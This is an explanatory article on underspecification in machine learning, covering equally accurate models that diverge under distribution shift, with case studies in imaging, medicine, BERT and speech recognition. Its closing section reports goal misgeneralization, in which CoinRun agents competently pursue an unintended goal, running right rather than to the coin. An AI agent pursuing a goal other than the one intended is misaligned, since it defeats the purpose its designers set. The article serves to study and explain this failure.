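# Underspecification in machine learning: models that agree in training and diverge in deployment

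## What does it mean for a learning problem to be underspecified?

A learning problem is underspecified when one training procedure could produce many models that score equally well on the available tests but behave differently in use. A developer who looks only at the test score cannot tell these models apart, so chance details of training, such as the random numbers used to start it, can determine how the finished system handles a new camera or a new group of patients. The idea took its current name from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study by forty researchers, most of them at Google. The study reported underspecification in systems for image recognition, medical diagnosis and language processing.

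Philosophers and statisticians had described versions of the problem long before. Researchers later found a similar problem in systems that learn to act, where training can fail to determine which goal the system pursues.

### Predictors, pipelines and tests

To build a program that tells birds from cars, a developer collects correctly labeled photographs and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters, or internal numbers, of a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The finished function, which takes a photograph and returns a label, is called a predictor. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a predictor. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) lists the usual steps: split the data at random, choose a family of functions (such as neural networks of a certain design), adjust the parameters to lower the average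 error on one part of the data, and use the other part to compare variants and keep the best. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples are also random, and a single number, the random seed, determines both.

Before relying on the predictor, the developer runs a held-out test, which measures accuracy on examples that were not used in training but come from the same distribution, with the same mix of cameras, places and subjects. A good score is evidence that the predictor will be accurate on future data of that kind, but not on the other kinds of data that often appear in deployment. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations met in training and those met in deployment.

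In an example from Teney and colleagues, birds in ordinary photo collections mostly appear in nature and cars in cities, so a predictor can get the labels right by recognising either the object or the background. Both solutions pass the held-out test, but a predictor that relies on the background will label a pigeon on a pavement as a car. Which solution training produces depends on the pipeline's inductive bias, meaning whatever tips a learner toward one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The design of the network and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters both contribute to this bias. No single bias suits every task. Shape is the right cue for birds, but Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture may be the sensible one for traffic signs or medical images.

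### Many solutions, one score

The simplest underspecified problem is one linear equation with two unknowns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell from the total that they didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples, four oranges and two apples, or a combination in between.

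If oranges go up to $4 and apples stay at $1, the basket with one orange costs $12 and the basket with four costs $18, so a new bill would show which basket it was. If both prices double, each basket costs $20 and the new bill does not distinguish them. Whether a change in conditions exposes the ambiguity therefore depends on the direction of the change, and even a large change can leave it hidden.

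In the journal version of their study, published under the same title, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified "when it can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". The formal version runs as follows. Let P be the distribution that the training data come from, and let the risk of a predictor f be its average error on examples from P. The near-optimal set, which D'Amour and colleagues write F*, holds every predictor whose risk is about as low as the lowest that any predictor in the chosen family can reach. With an explicit tolerance ε, a small number,

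F* = { f : risk(f) ≤ lowest risk + ε }.

A tolerance above zero is reasonable because a finite test set cannot reliably rank predictors whose scores differ by less than the sampling error. Two networks with different parameters count here as one predictor if they give the same output on every input.

A large set of near-optimal predictors is a problem only when its members behave differently in deployment. Even if one of them has all the properties the developer wants, the pipeline may return another, because it selects on a score that the two share. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe this as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. To find the gap, they use stress tests, which are evaluations that probe behaviour the held-out test does not check.

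### A worked case: forecasting an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues show the effect in a model small enough to work by hand. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a standard tool of epidemiology, sorts a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who are past it. The transmission rate b is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. D is the number of days a person stays infectious on average. With s for the share of the population still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

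dI/dt = (b·s − 1/D)·I.

Early in an outbreak, s is very nearly 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine that difference and almost nothing else about b and D.

The following two diseases are an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the study.

| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate b (per day) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
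| Days infectious, D | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, b − 1/D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reproduction number, R = bD | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | about 15% | about 1.5% |
| Share infected by the end | about 80% | about 31% |

In a large city, 100 infections become about 400 after two weeks with either disease. A held-out test on a few days withheld from those same weeks would not separate them. The difference comes later and depends on R, the number of people one case infects at the outset. Infections stop rising when each case infects only one other person on average, which happens once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. From this condition Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the share infected at the peak, which for an outbreak that starts from very few cases is

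1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

This gives 1 − 1.693/2, or 0.153, for R = 2 and 1 − 1.182/1.2, or 0.015, for R = 1.2. In a city of a million, roughly 153,000 people would be ill at once if R were 2, compared with roughly 15,000 if R were 1.2.

Many other pairs also fit. An early growth rate of 0.1 requires b = 0.1 + 1/D, so R = 1 + 0.1·D. Any value of D is consistent with the early counts, and R rises with D. The solutions therefore form a curve, much as several different baskets fit the fruit bill.

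D'Amour and colleagues simulated a complete epidemic from the SIR equations, then fitted b and D to the early infections alone. The model used exactly the right equations, so its form could not cause forecast errors. Yet fits that matched the early infections identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the forecast depended largely on the starting guess for D. More counts from the same early weeks would sharpen the estimate of the growth rate but leave D about as uncertain. Epidemiologists get around this with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which help constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet, which help constrain b.

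### Failures that look similar

A predictor with an excellent test score can also fail for reasons unrelated to underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues single out structural failure, in which the predictor that scores best on the training distribution must use a misleading feature. Their example comes from dermatology, where doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, with and without ink, and ran both sets through a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign lesions without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58.

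An ink mark records a doctor's suspicion, which may rest on information that the photograph does not show. According to D'Amour and colleagues, a predictor that ignored the ink would therefore score worse on the training distribution, so any pipeline that selects for score will produce a predictor that uses it. In the bird and car examples, by contrast, the object alone is enough for a correct label, so a predictor that ignores the background can score just as well.

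A practical test is to train the same pipeline several times, changing only the random seed. If every copy has the same defect, the cause is probably structural. If only some copies have it, although all of them score alike, the pipeline is underspecified. Disagreement between copies is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement does not rule it out, because a strong inductive bias can push every run toward the same wrong solution even when the near-optimal set contains a better one. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat retraining with new seeds as a conservative probe. Winkler and colleagues examined a single network, so their experiment cannot show whether the ink failure was structural or due to underspecification. When they cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network correctly classified 97.2% of the benign lesions as benign, which hints that the skin itself carried most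 of the information. If that was also true of the training images, the ink was an optional shortcut and the case belongs in the same category as the bird example.

Structural failures and underspecification need different remedies. To fix a structural failure, the developer has to change the data or the objective, and may have to accept a lower score on the old distribution. In an underspecified problem, a sound predictor with an equally good score already exists, and the developer has to get the pipeline to return it.

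Overfitting is easier to distinguish from underspecification. An overfitted predictor has fit chance patterns in its training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same distribution. A held-out test detects this failure, and predictors in the near-optimal set have passed that test.

People who work with language models also use "underspecified" in an unrelated sense, to describe a prompt that omits something the user cares about, such as the length or audience of a requested text. That ambiguity is in an instruction to a trained model, and a clarifying question can resolve it. Underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues concerns which model training produces, and it can be present even when every instruction is clear.

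### Older versions of the problem

Underspecification is closely related to what philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by evidence, an idea usually traced to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two strands in their work. In holist underdetermination, a failed prediction does not show which of the many assumptions behind it was wrong. The machine learning problem resembles the second strand, contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. The standard example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite number of points, and although each new point rules out infinitely many curves, infinitely many remain.

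Underspecification can be temporary, as in the epidemic example, where counts from later weeks would reveal the true D, though too late to help the forecast. It can also be permanent, as in Newton's mechanics, which gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole stands still or drifts at a constant velocity, so we could never observe which is true.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the puzzle in 1955 with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit every observation, but they predict different colours for the first emerald mined after that date.

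Hardly anyone would bet on grue, and the philosopher Larry Laudan built an objection on that kind of reaction. He argued that much talk of underdetermination treats every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable, when ordinary principles of good reasoning exclude most of them. The same objection would defeat a theory of underspecification that relied only on the existence of strange functions that fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues' definition avoids it by counting only the predictors that a pipeline could return. Experiments can then test whether real pipelines return predictors that differ in ways that matter.

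A learning program cannot work without some principle, beyond agreement with the data, for choosing among the rules that fit. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of ten possible inputs, and a learner has the answers for six. Sixteen rules agree with all six answers. For any input the learner has not seen, eight of those rules give yes and eight give no. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either answer, so a learner that guesses must rely on something else, which Mitchell called bias.

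Breiman (2001) described this problem in statistical models and named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. In Breiman's example, an analyst wants to predict an outcome from the best five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations will typically have errors within 1% of the lowest, but each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting values each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) admits to noticing only after the large Google study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

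Breiman and D'Amour differ over what to do next. Breiman proposed averaging many of the competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. D'Amour agrees that averaging has this benefit but compares the situation to a causal question that the data cannot settle, where averaging contradictory answers rarely gives the right one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates Breiman's point that an analyst with many equally good models cannot tell which of them generated the data. Yet Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see having many such models as mostly good, at least for noisy data in tables, because a user can choose among equally accurate models for their other merits. To do that, the user must know which merits to look for and have a way to check for them.

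Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted the focus from explanations to the people who receive the predictions. They define predictive multiplicity as the existence of nearly equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same case. Their smallest example has 100 data points, 25 at each corner of a square, with one diagonal pair of corners labelled positive and the other negative. No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifiers misclassify one corner. There are four such classifiers, one for each corner. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on half the points, and all four never agree on any point. In data on criminal defendants, collected by the news organisation ProPublica to study a risk score named COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed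 its predictions for over 17% of individuals. Across all the competing models within that margin, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of individuals.

Accuracy limits this kind of conflict. Two classifiers that disagree about a yes-or-no case cannot both be right, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues prove that the share of conflicting predictions is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. As errors approach zero, so does the conflict. This bound does not apply to underspecification, which, as Teney and colleagues stress, concerns behaviour outside the training distribution. Two bird predictors could both make no errors on familiar photographs and still disagree about every pigeon in a city street.

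### Policies, rewards and levels

A predictor gives one answer per input, while reinforcement learning produces a system, called the agent, that takes a series of actions in its surroundings, called the environment. For example, the agent might be a program that steers a character through a maze. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each available action. After every action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which is calculated by a reward function that the designer has written.

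The return is the total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at successive steps, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9 and a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, an agent that gets the reward at step 5 has a return of about 0.59, and one that gets it at step 10 has a return of about 0.35. Discounting therefore favors the shorter route, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

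A level is one environment from a family, such as one maze layout among the thousands that a generator can draw. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return over the training levels, and the held-out test measures average return on fresh levels from the same generator. In this setting, the near-optimal set contains every policy whose average return on the training distribution is within a small tolerance of the best. Reward usually plays no part after training, and two policies that earned the same return on every training level may head for different places in a new kind of level. When an agent remains competent in such a level but pursues a goal other than the intended one, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

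## How differently do equally accurate models behave when conditions change?

Two models trained identically except for the random seed can score within a tenth of a point of each other on a held-out test but several points apart on altered data. The gap depends heavily on the alteration, and for some changes it is negligible. Across models of different designs, a better held-out score usually goes with a better score on other data. Much of the evidence comes from the 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, and other researchers have since run similar experiments on newer and larger systems.

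### The retraining experiment

The researchers retrain a pipeline that already works well, changing one small detail each time, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models score nearly the same on held-out data, then run the same stress tests on each model, chosen to match something the application requires.

When stress-test scores differ, D'Amour and colleagues compare the spread with the spread on the held-out test or with a familiar difference, such as the gap between two network designs. They also check whether models that score higher on the held-out test score higher on the stress test. If so, some models are simply a little better than others, and a developer could find the best one with the usual test. They measure this with the rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Lastly, they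 check that the differences are systematic, since a small test set can make identical models look different by chance.

Researchers use three kinds of stress test to compare equally accurate models. A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the scores across groups. A shifted test uses data from another distribution, such as pictures from a new camera or familiar pictures with artificial blur. A contrastive test changes a detail in a single example that should not matter, such as "man" to "woman" in a sentence about a doctor, and checks whether the output changes. Contrastive tests can reveal behavior that average scores hide.

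### Damaged and unusual photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also prepared 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a far bigger collection, JFT-300M. The BiT copies shared this earlier training, called pretraining, and differed only in fine-tuning, the shorter training on ImageNet that followed. For fine-tuning, the researchers varied the seed and the way of drawing the starting values.

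The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which artificially damages the ordinary test photographs, here at its strongest setting. The table shows average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
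| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, a ResNet-50 copy one standard deviation above the average gets about 22% right, and one a standard deviation below gets about 17%. Held-out accuracy isn't useful for predicting which copies will do worse, because its correlation with accuracy on the damaged pictures was too weak to distinguish from zero for both networks tested.

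BiT, a larger network trained on more data, did better than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies did not always vary less in accuracy. They varied a third as much as ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures and more than twice as much on pictures with altered contrast. Part of the contrast result may be a floor effect, because ResNet-50 copies that get only 9% right have little room to differ.

The evidence is weaker for ObjectNet, the test closest to ordinary use, which consists of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The standard deviation in accuracy across copies was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT, and for BiT the held-out score predicted the ObjectNet score to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The differences between copies were still larger than chance would produce. If errors had fallen at random among the ResNet-50 copies, a spread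 this wide would have appeared about twice in a thousand trials. But a developer who found the best copy would gain well under a point of accuracy over a typical one.

Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories shared with ObjectNet, and to 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. Some of that increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two copies that both misidentify an object can give it different wrong labels.

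### Eyes and skin

One of the medical systems checks photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times, each time with new random starting values, and tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

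The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the held-out set. The new-camera set had only 287 examples, compared with 3,712 in the held-out set, so sampling error alone could have widened the spread. A statistical test that accounts for the two sizes gave a p-value of 0.007, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand. The risks predicted by two of the copies matched actual disease rates about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but the copies' calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic that sets one risk threshold for referring patients could therefore refer different numbers of people depending on which copy it received.

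Results for a skin-disease classifier are much weaker evidence than the retinal experiment. Ten copies of the classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but accuracy varies more in small groups anyway. To see how much of the variation was noise, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test cases and measured the spread in the random groups. The variation in skin types II, III and V was consistent with noise (p-values of 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). Only type IV stood out, with a p-value of 0.03, but a standard correction for comparing four groups would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0125. The researchers call these results exploratory.

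### Stereotypes in language models

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its 340-million-parameter version five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave them 100 predictors for each task.

In one task, the predictor rates how similar two sentences are. The contrastive test compares "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A predictor that ignores gender gives both pairs the same rating on average. For each predictor, the researchers calculated the correlation, across many professions, between the gap in the two ratings and the share of women in that profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the predictors did well on the ordinary task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ones.

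The result was similar for the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found values from 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of system, so changing the seed changed the correlation about as much as changing the type of system. The more accurate predictors did not rely much more on gender in either task. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns.

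Some of this variation comes from pretraining, because predictors fine-tuned from the same BERT copy tended to resemble one another. Even before fine-tuning, the five pretrained copies' scores on StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotyped word choices, spanned 3.35 points, more than the spread among the top six models on its public leaderboard at the time. A team that downloads one pretrained model may therefore inherit a tendency that another run of the same training would not have produced.

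A third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% on the main test set, but scores on most of the stress tests varied much more. Copies that did well on one stress test often did no better on others, so a good score on one is little evidence of good scores on the rest. Accuracy on the main test set was also generally a poor predictor of stress test scores, with some exceptions. For example, its rank correlation with accuracy on sentences containing spelling errors was about 0.4.

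### Genetic scores and hospital records

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of many genetic variants and, like the epidemic model, involves no neural network. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so analysts group these into clusters and use one variant from each. Within the original population, the score is about equally accurate whichever variant they choose.

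D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye. Each score used different variants to represent the same clusters of correlated variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.135, so a score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other. A widely used method for choosing the variants did slightly better than the alternatives among British participants but no better among the others.

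The last case is a network that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It was trained on records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Such records reflect staff routines as well as patients' health. For example, a blood test taken outside the usual morning round may mean that a doctor is already worried. Routines differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that relies on them may fail at another hospital or at a later date.

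The researchers trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit. Held-out scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that rewards both catching injuries and avoiding false alarms. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between copies. The changes reversed different numbers of decisions in two copies that differed only in their seed, mostly at different moments or for different patients.

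A preliminary follow-up helps to distinguish underspecification from structural failure. When the researchers removed time of day from the training data, held-out performance did not get worse. Relying on the time of day was therefore optional, like relying on the background in the bird photographs.

### Speech recognition and larger models

These experiments used systems that are now old. More recently, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned six copies of Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built around a language model, in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026). They trained each copy on 460 hours of clean recordings with a different random seed. The copies' word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The copy with the lowest error rate on the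 held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

All six copies started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and the effects of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers disabled dropout. The effect was smaller in a version with an 8-billion-parameter language model, where three seeds gave a spread of 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

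For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test recordings of a single run, was only 1.76 points wide because it leaves out the variation from retraining. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how much the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure of inequality between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, however, compression accounted for most of the variation.

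When the same experiment used 960 hours of more varied speech for training, the seed had a larger effect than compression on 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. The amount of speech alone does not seem to explain the drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. A comparison of equal numbers of clean and mixed recordings suggested that variety was the cause, but six seeds were too few to confirm it.

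Recent experiments on pretrained models give similar results, with some qualifications. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned five times each on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed shifted a benchmark score by about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. Because the benchmark score itself changed, this is stronger evidence of noisy training than of models with equal scores behaving differently.

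*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the closest match to the original experiment, covers 278 models pretrained with different seeds. Their final pretraining losses, a measure of error, were within 5% of one another, but after they were fine-tuned on the same task, their ability to generalise beyond the training distribution varied 7.2-fold. Models that never generalised fitted the familiar examples as well as models that did.

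### When one system seems better than another

Variation between seeds also complicates claims that a new method beats an old one. Researchers usually compare one trained copy of each and calculate the uncertainty from the number of test cases. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation from retraining. If SE is the ordinary standard error of the difference between methods A and B, and δ is the standard deviation of each method's score across seeds, the new standard error for comparing two systems that outline organs or tumours in scans is

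√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²).

A larger test set reduces SE but leaves the δ terms unchanged. If each δ is one percentage point, the total cannot fall below about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test data, there would then be roughly a 24% chance that a model with an observed lead of one point was actually the worse one. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, a model generally needed a lead of more than three points before the risk of wrongly calling it better fell below 5%, and a larger lead when the test set was small.

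Sanchez and colleagues chose one point as a typical standard deviation across seeds, based on earlier medical-imaging studies where it ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. Those studies had a few hundred cases each, and they expect less variation in larger ones. Their calculation also uses overall scores, so it does not measure how much two systems with the same overall score may differ for particular groups of patients.

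### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that equally accurate models often remain similarly accurate when conditions change comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, kept nearly the same order on CIFAR-10.2, a new set made in a similar way. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% among 162 models.

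Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. A developer who expects such a shift can therefore pick the model with the best held-out score and reasonably expect it to score best on the shifted data too. Changing the network size, training length or number of training examples moved models along the line relating the two scores, and rarely away from it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

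Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a held-out accuracy of 90% becomes about 81.5%, and 99% becomes about 94.8%. The random displacement hardly matters when d is large, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

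This argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the model learned. The line can disappear if the shift targets a feature that some models use and others ignore, as happens in D'Amour and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a simplified network.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to the trend. One is Camelyon17, a dataset where models learn to detect breast cancer in tissue slides and are then tested on slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Adding a certain kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures weakened the trend too, and the line then explained only 44% of the variation.

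### How a trend and a spread can coexist

Shifted accuracy can closely follow held-out accuracy across designs and still vary widely between seeds of one design, because designs differ much more in held-out accuracy than seeds do. Suppose, for illustration, that held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across designs, that shifted accuracy rises one point for every held-out point, and that chance details of training move each copy about 1 point off this line. The trend contributes a variance of 10², or 100, and chance contributes 1, so the trend explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variation in shifted accuracy. Among copies of a single design, held-out accuracy may have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The trend then contributes a variance of 0.01 against the same 1 from chance, and explains about 1% of the variation.

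In the ImageNet results of D'Amour and colleagues, BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10.3 points on the held-out test and by 35.8 points on pixelated pictures. The second gap is far larger than the 2.4-point standard deviation between ResNet-50 seeds, so choosing the better system matters more than finding a good seed. But once a developer has chosen a system, held-out accuracy is of little help in choosing between copies trained from different seeds.

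Miller and colleagues' plots also suggest that large differences in average accuracy between seeds are uncommon. Each point is usually a single trained model, not an average over several seeds, so frequent large differences would have scattered the points. On CIFAR-10.2, the fit is too close for such differences to be common. Models that differ only in seed may still make different mistakes, and average accuracy does not reveal patterns such as BERT's reliance on gender.

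### When higher accuracy makes things worse

When models' scores on shifted data are plotted against their held-out scores, the line can also slope downward. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) connects the shape of such plots to their causes, using ID for in-distribution and OOD for out-of-distribution. An upward line suggests a mild shift. A vertical line, where models have equal held-out scores but widely varying shifted scores, indicates underspecification. A downward line points to structural failure, because the features that raise the held-out score hurt performance after the shift.

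Teney and colleagues used the Camelyon17 slides to test whether accuracy at a new hospital can fall as accuracy at familiar hospitals rises. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the final layer of each with ten more seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, models that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. When the researchers pooled all the networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the results formed a vertical line and the decline was no longer visible. They argue that earlier studies missed downward trends because those studies sampled too narrow a range of models. Ordinary training produced only a faint decline over a narrow range of held-out accuracy, and the decline became obvious only with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Without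 that method, the researchers also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

Another objection, from Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that most popular benchmarks do not change misleading features in a way that would harm a model relying on them. For example, a model that recognises birds by the trees behind them will pass a shifted test if the birds in the new pictures are still in trees. If so, an upward line may reflect the benchmark's design more than the model's robustness.

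Averaging over a test set can also produce a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a new source. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset in which the relationship reversed, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

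An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlation on models not used in the search. The trend stayed positive in random subsets, and there was almost no trend in subsets of the hardest images, so the reversal is unlikely to just reflect hard cases or wrong labels. The size of the affected subset varied greatly between datasets. In PACS, a benchmark that tests recognition of objects in sketches, the researchers found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the images.

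Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports the weaker claim that models with higher scores on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset. Models that improved overall did worse on some patients, including people with an enlarged central chest region or disorders of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

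## How can a correct reward leave an agent's goal undetermined?

A reward function can score every possible situation correctly and still leave an agent's goal undetermined, because the agent learns only from the rewards it receives during training. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, those rewards can't favour one over the other. The agent may then learn the unintended goal and pursue it skilfully when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, all in simple video games.

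### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, and nothing else earns a reward. In the levels Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The table shows what a competent agent would earn with each of two goals.

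| Goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the right-hand end | 10 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin on the way |

The reward function is correct in both columns, since the designer wants the agent to get the coin and the agent earns nothing without it. But all the training levels are in the first column, where the agent earns the same reward whichever of the two goals it pursues.

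The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with every random seed the researchers tried, so the learner's inductive bias probably favours going right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the coin experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds, and also tested the agents with the coin made invisible. The agents scored almost the same whether or not they could see the coin, which suggests that they collected it only when they bumped into it by accident.

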